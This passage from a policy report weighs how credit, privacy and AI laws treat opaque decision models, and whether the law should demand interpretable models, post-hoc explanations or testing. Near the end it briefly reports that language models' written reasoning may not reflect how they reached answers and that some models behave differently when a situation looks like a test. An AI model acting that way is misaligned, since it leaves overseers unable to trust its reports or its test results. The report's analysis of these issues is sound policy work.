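The bureau addressed opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone. In a footnote to the circular, the bureau warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

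*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used.

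The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It no longer offers them as its interpretation of the law, but they never imposed legal requirements of their own. The Act and the regulation still require specific and accurate reasons. A copy of Regulation B that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still contains the rule against ticking the closest reason on the form.

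The bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Cooley, 2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns notices of refusal. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The 2023 circular described the notices as a way to detect discrimination. They may now matter more to applicants who suspect it, because unequal results alone no longer establish a breach of the regulation.

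Even after the withdrawal, the regulation makes no exception for complex models, and the official commentary requires lenders to give their actual reasons. A lender could still use the withdrawal to argue that it need only do its best to explain a complex model. The withdrawal has also made it less certain that the federal bureau would enforce the requirement strictly, but state authorities and other federal agencies can enforce the Act too, and applicants can sue.

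### A French rule against self-revising algorithms

France's Constitutional Council ruled in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 that a public authority that lets an algorithm decide alone must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to each person in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to them. Authorities therefore may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

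This excludes a network that keeps learning from new cases while in use, unless officials approve the changes, but not necessarily one whose weights stay fixed after training. Officials would still have to give the detailed explanation, and it is hard to see how they could do that for a network with a billion weights. The Council did not say whether thorough testing would be enough to show that officials have command of a system whose workings nobody can interpret.

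The rule is also stricter about secrecy than the Court of Justice is. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without harming certain protected interests, such as national defence, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. All these limits apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so an authority can avoid them by having an official make a real decision with the algorithm's help.

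### Laws on the largest models

Two recent state laws on the most capable AI models mainly address what developers do to prevent disasters, and neither entitles anyone to the reasons for a particular output. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for such reports.

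A developer can therefore comply with both laws without being able to explain any of its model's answers. If a bank used such a model to refuse loans, Regulation B would still require the bank to give reasons, but these two laws would not require the developer to help.

### One refused loan under each rule

The toy loan network at the start of this report gave an applicant a risk score of 0.794. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5, and the inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 stand for an income of 20,000 a year, debts of 30,000 and three years at the same address. The amounts are in euros if the applicant lives in Vienna and dollars if they live in Ohio.

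A score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of zero, so the applicant's raw score would have to fall by 1.35. Each extra 10,000 of income lowers it by 0.5, so an income just over 47,000 would have been enough, as would debts just under 13,800. Ten years at the same address would not have been enough, because the raw score would still have been 1.0.

To find the reasons for the American notice, the bank could replace the applicant's inputs one at a time with the average for people who just passed. If those averages are an income of 40,000, debts of 24,000 and four years at the address, the raw score falls by 1.0 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.05 for the address, so income and debt are the main reasons. The table shows what the bank would have to tell the applicant in December 2026.

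| Rule | What the bank would have to say | Could an opaque model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the network decides alone | Which data it used, how it used them, and perhaps that an income above 47,000 or debts below 13,800 would have changed the result | The figures, yes; the principles, often not |
| Consumer credit directive, once national law applies it | How the automated assessment worked and how it affected the decision, even if an employee made the final choice | The effect on the decision, yes; the logic, often not |
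| AI Act, Article 86 | Possibly nothing before December 2027; later, for instance, that the network put the risk at 79% and an employee saw no reason to disagree | Mostly, because the explanation is about the system's role |
| Regulation B | "Income" and "existing debt" | Yes, if the bank can show that these were the main reasons |
| French rule on public authorities | Nothing, because the lender is a private bank | Not needed here; doubtful for a public lender |
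| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | Not needed |

The bank can calculate the figures for the GDPR in the same way even if the network has a billion weights. With many inputs, it may take too long to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but the Court of Justice did not require the smallest change. If the bank retrains the network every few weeks, the figures can go out of date, and an applicant who comes back a year later earning 48,000 may be refused again.

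Regulation B is harder to satisfy when a model uses hundreds of inputs. The four largest reasons might account for only a small part of a refusal, with the rest spread over factors too minor to list. The bank could send a notice in the right form that lists accurate factors, and the applicant would still learn little about why the bank refused.

The rule fits even less well if the bank gives a language model the applicant's bank statements to read. The statements have no "income" and "debt" columns for the bank to change one at a time. The bank could delete some payments and see whether the answer changes. If deleting the payments to a trade union reverses the refusal, the model may have counted the payments themselves against the applicant, or it may have used them to infer the applicant's profession. The bank has to name the factor the model actually considered, and this test can't show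 which one it was.

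## Should the law demand interpretable models, added explanations or testing?

Existing laws let a bank refuse loans with an opaque network as long as it gives true reasons, but people outside the bank often can't check whether the reasons are true. Lawmakers who want more than this can choose among three policies, each of which rests on a different view of opacity:

- **Ban avoidable black boxes.** An organisation may not use an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. This policy treats opacity as a choice that developers can usually avoid.
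- **Rely on added explanations.** An organisation may use any model if it supplies post-hoc explanations of good quality. This assumes that people can learn enough about single decisions even when nobody understands the whole model.
- **Rely on testing.** An organisation has to prove that its model works, before and during use. Opacity may then be unavoidable, but it matters little if the model is reliable.

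### Who has to prove that no interpretable model exists?

Rudin proposes the ban for certain high-stakes decisions, and suggests that selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum and release their models to the public, instead of charging for each use. Rudin concedes that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

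Rudin would let organisations use a black box only when no interpretable model can do the same task as well, and would make them responsible for meeting that condition. Nobody can prove in general that no such model exists. Even the proof that CORELS supplies covers only rule lists, not additive models, points cards or anything not yet invented. A law that required organisations to prove this would therefore ban black boxes altogether. If critics instead had to produce an interpretable model that performed as well, the ban would seldom apply, because critics rarely have the organisation's data.

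A workable law could divide the burden. The bank would have to fit several kinds of interpretable model and test them on the same loans as its network. A regulator or an approved researcher could then use the bank's data to try to build better interpretable models. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule of this kind, which would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. A company that wants to sell a black box has a reason to fit the alternatives badly. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to prevent this, but critics would need to be able to repeat the comparison.

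The ban would also allow a black box that is only slightly more accurate than an interpretable model. If a network is right about 74% of borrowers and the best additive model about 73%, and a large test confirms the gap, the bank may keep its network. Lawmakers might still prefer the additive model, partly because people can sensibly combine a model they understand with other information. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. They can't do this well unless they know what the score already includes.

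### Explanations from someone with an interest in the outcome

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector wants the same thing as the doctors who use it, so it has good reason to choose the most revealing explanations. A bank that has refused a loan has different interests from the applicant, who may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

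A bank can find an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues used a common kind of black box and German credit data with 20 inputs. For each person, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "the decision would have been different if…". If one of these mentioned the applicant's foreign birthplace, the bank could send another. The bank can also choose the explanation method. On a dataset about incomes, SHAP, LIME and two other methods gave markedly different explanations of a single prediction by one model.

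Even if a regulator fixed the explanation method, the bank could still affect the explanation through its choice of model. The researchers trained a linear regression and a random forest that were about equally accurate on a diabetes dataset and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even where the models agreed, SHAP could give quite different explanations. For a typical person in the German data, fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed a boosted-tree model's decision would also have reversed a logistic regression's.

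Such explanations can contradict each other without being false. Suppose one bank refuses anyone who earns less than $35,000, another refuses anyone who owes more than $20,000, and the two rules predict repayment equally well. Both banks refuse an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $25,000. The first bank can truthfully say that earning $5,000 more would have helped and paying off debt would not, while the second can truthfully say the opposite.

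Both rules in this example are easy to read, so using an interpretable model doesn't remove the problem. The bank has less freedom, because the model itself determines what counted against the applicant, but the bank can still choose whichever accurate model gives the most convenient reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

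They also argue that anyone able to check an explanation no longer needs it. An examiner can confirm that an explanation matches the model only by submitting invented cases to the model. With that access, the examiner could test for discrimination directly, for instance with thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in birthplace.

This is convincing for regulators but less so for applicants, who can't run the model and want to know what to do next. "You would have got the loan with debts below $20,000" is useful even if the bank picked it from 100 true statements. Rao's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such statements, because it concerns substitutes for whole models. Lawmakers could make them more useful by requiring banks to give several at a time and honour them for a few months. But a bank that discriminates could meet these conditions, so explanations can't be the main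 protection against discrimination.

### Proof that the model works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, relying on evidence that it helped patients. London would judge medical AI in the same way. In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues warned that post-hoc explanations may give doctors a false sense of understanding, and urged regulators to focus on whether medical AI is safe and effective.

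Critics reply that tests miss failures nobody thought to test for. Rudin gives the example of a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images taken with portable machines. Hospitals often use these machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict illness.

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's portable X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 20% of its other X-rays. A network that used only the word "portable" on the image would be right 80% of the time, and further tests at that hospital would confirm the figure. At a hospital where every machine is portable and 30% of patients have pneumonia, the same network would diagnose pneumonia in everyone and be right only 30% of the time.

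Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. Tests at other hospitals could also expose it, but only if those hospitals used portable machines differently. Developers who rely on testing can therefore still use explanations. Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc methods useful for debugging in cooperative settings like this one, where developers want to find their own mistakes.

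Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

Monitoring can catch some errors that the tests miss, if people find out when the model was wrong. A hospital usually learns later whether a patient had pneumonia, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count those mistakes. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for a model that developers retrain every few weeks, because the evidence for one version may not apply to the next.

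### Human decision-makers are opaque too

London also argued that the opacity of machine learning is much like that of ordinary medical judgement. Radiologists can't observe what their own brains do, and a loan officer may make up a plausible reason after deciding. It can therefore seem unfair to demand more of software than of people.

One reply is that people usually explain themselves to someone they will deal with again. Bordt and colleagues note that this gives them a reason to be truthful, because we would stop trusting them if we caught them giving false reasons. A bank turning down a one-time applicant has much less to lose by giving false reasons.

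Another reply is that the law often requires a justification rather than a description of a mental process. A judge's written reasons let a higher court decide whether the evidence and the law support the judgment, whatever went on in the judge's head. A list of the inputs that most affected a score doesn't show whether the score was justified. Scale also matters, because a bank's network may apply the same prejudice to every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only one branch.

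However, software is easier to examine than people in one respect. An examiner can give a network the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's birthplace, and repeat this 10,000 times, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the pattern. Human opacity is therefore a good argument for testing software thoroughly, but a poor one for expecting less of it.

People can also use a machine's supposed opacity to avoid blame. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which administrators got priority over frontline health workers for Covid-19 vaccines. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

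### Does the public prefer accuracy or explanations?

Whether people prefer explanations to accuracy depends on how researchers ask. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents. Researchers told them that AI can be faster and more accurate than people but that nobody may be able to explain its decisions. In response, 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, while 8% thought accuracy was more important. The 62% appears to include the 37% who wanted humans to make the decisions, so many of them may have been rejecting automated decisions altogether. Global Government Forum's *License to build* also reports that the public values explanations above extra accuracy when the government uses AI.

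Nussberger and colleagues got the opposite result in a study of 1,344 Americans. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but impossible to explain and one that was fully explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. In the researchers' earlier studies, high stakes had also made people rate explanations as more important. The slider's endpoints favoured accuracy, because an AI that is never accurate is useless even if it can be fully explained. The researchers add that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may also have pushed participants towards accuracy.

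Two citizens' juries gave people more time to think. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe how 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose between a system that was better than human experts but gave no explanation, one that matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one that was worse than the experts but gave a full explanation.

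| Use | Most accurate, no explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 92% | 6% | 3% |
| Selecting job applicants | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Criminal justice | 22% | 36% | 42% |

Some jurors compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. A patient who is repeatedly passed over for a kidney might want an explanation. In the other two cases, jurors valued explanations partly because they help people improve their chances next time and find bias in the system.

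Thirty-six people are too few to give precise percentages for the whole country, and the two juries split differently over job applicants. But the difference between medical and other uses is large, and the UK survey found a difference in the same direction. A lack of transparency worried 54% of respondents when AI assesses loans and 41% when it looks for cancer in scans. Explanations seem to matter most to people in what Bordt and colleagues would call adversarial settings.

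The jurors and the participants in Nussberger and colleagues' research had to assume that getting explanations meant accepting lower accuracy. Their answers therefore don't support using a black box where an interpretable model is equally accurate.

### How financial supervisors handle the choice

Bank supervisors have to decide this question because banks already want to use these models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed five countries' guidelines on banks' models in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Many of the guidelines don't mention explainability, but they call for a bank's board to understand its models and for independent staff to judge whether the models are sound. Banks also have to check riskier models more strictly. A model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier, so banks have to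 give the most thorough explanations for the models they find hardest to explain.

Supervisors disagree about how well banks must understand the models they buy from other companies. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. American guidance lets banks rely more on testing. They can change the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and compare the results with those of other models.

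Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose combining all three policies. As a first step, supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs in a range of conditions. This resembles Rudin's weaker proposal. Banks would also use several explanation methods for black boxes, because a single method may not be informative enough.

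Supervisors could then allow a model that falls slightly short of their standards for explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". Here the paper is stricter than Rudin's ban, which would allow a black box with any real advantage. In return, the bank might have to test the model frequently, add human oversight and install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. It would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a serious fault.

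Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses need more caution, because a bank benefits if its model underestimates the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loan, or setting a stricter minimum for the capital requirements they produce. A minimum limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody understands how the model works. For example, if the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the minimum is 80% of that, a bank whose network calculates €60 million would still have to hold €80 million.

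These are the researchers' proposals, not rules. The researchers also assume a larger trade-off between performance and explanation than the evidence on tabular data supports. However, requiring banks to test simpler models would show whether the trade-off exists in each case.

### Which policy fits which kind of model?

For credit scoring and other uses of tabular data, the law could reasonably make interpretable models the default, because they usually perform within a point or two of black boxes. In lending, the bank and the applicant also have opposing interests, and the bank can't tell which of the people it refused would have repaid. A lender that wanted to use a neural network would have to show that it clearly outperformed well-built interpretable models, on data a regulator could re-examine. Regulators should test the interpretable models for discrimination too, because a formula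 everyone can read may still rely on biased records.

Testing is better suited to medical imaging. Patients and doctors both want the right diagnosis, and later events often reveal mistakes. Regulators could require trials at several hospitals with different equipment, followed by monitoring, while developers use post-hoc explanations to look for shortcuts such as relying on the word "portable". Developers should also have to report how well interpretable networks perform, since these sometimes match ordinary ones, as with knee X-rays. If a hospital uses the images to decide who gets a scarce treatment, patients' interests conflict and the case for an interpretable model is stronger.

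For general-purpose language models, a ban on avoidable black boxes would have little effect, because no interpretable model is as capable. Post-hoc explanations cover only part of what these models do, and the reasoning the models write out may not reflect how they reached an answer. Testing is difficult too, because people can ask for almost anything, the same question can produce different answers, and some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Regulators would do better to set rules for each use, since ordinary testing may be enough for a tool that summarises meetings but not for one that refuses loans.

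A bank could still use a language model in lending if the model didn't make the decision. The model could read an applicant's bank statements and fill in their income, rent and debts, and the bank could then use a points card to calculate the score. The model might misread a statement, but the applicant could see the wrong figure and dispute it, as Glenn Rodríguez did with question 19 on his COMPAS form.
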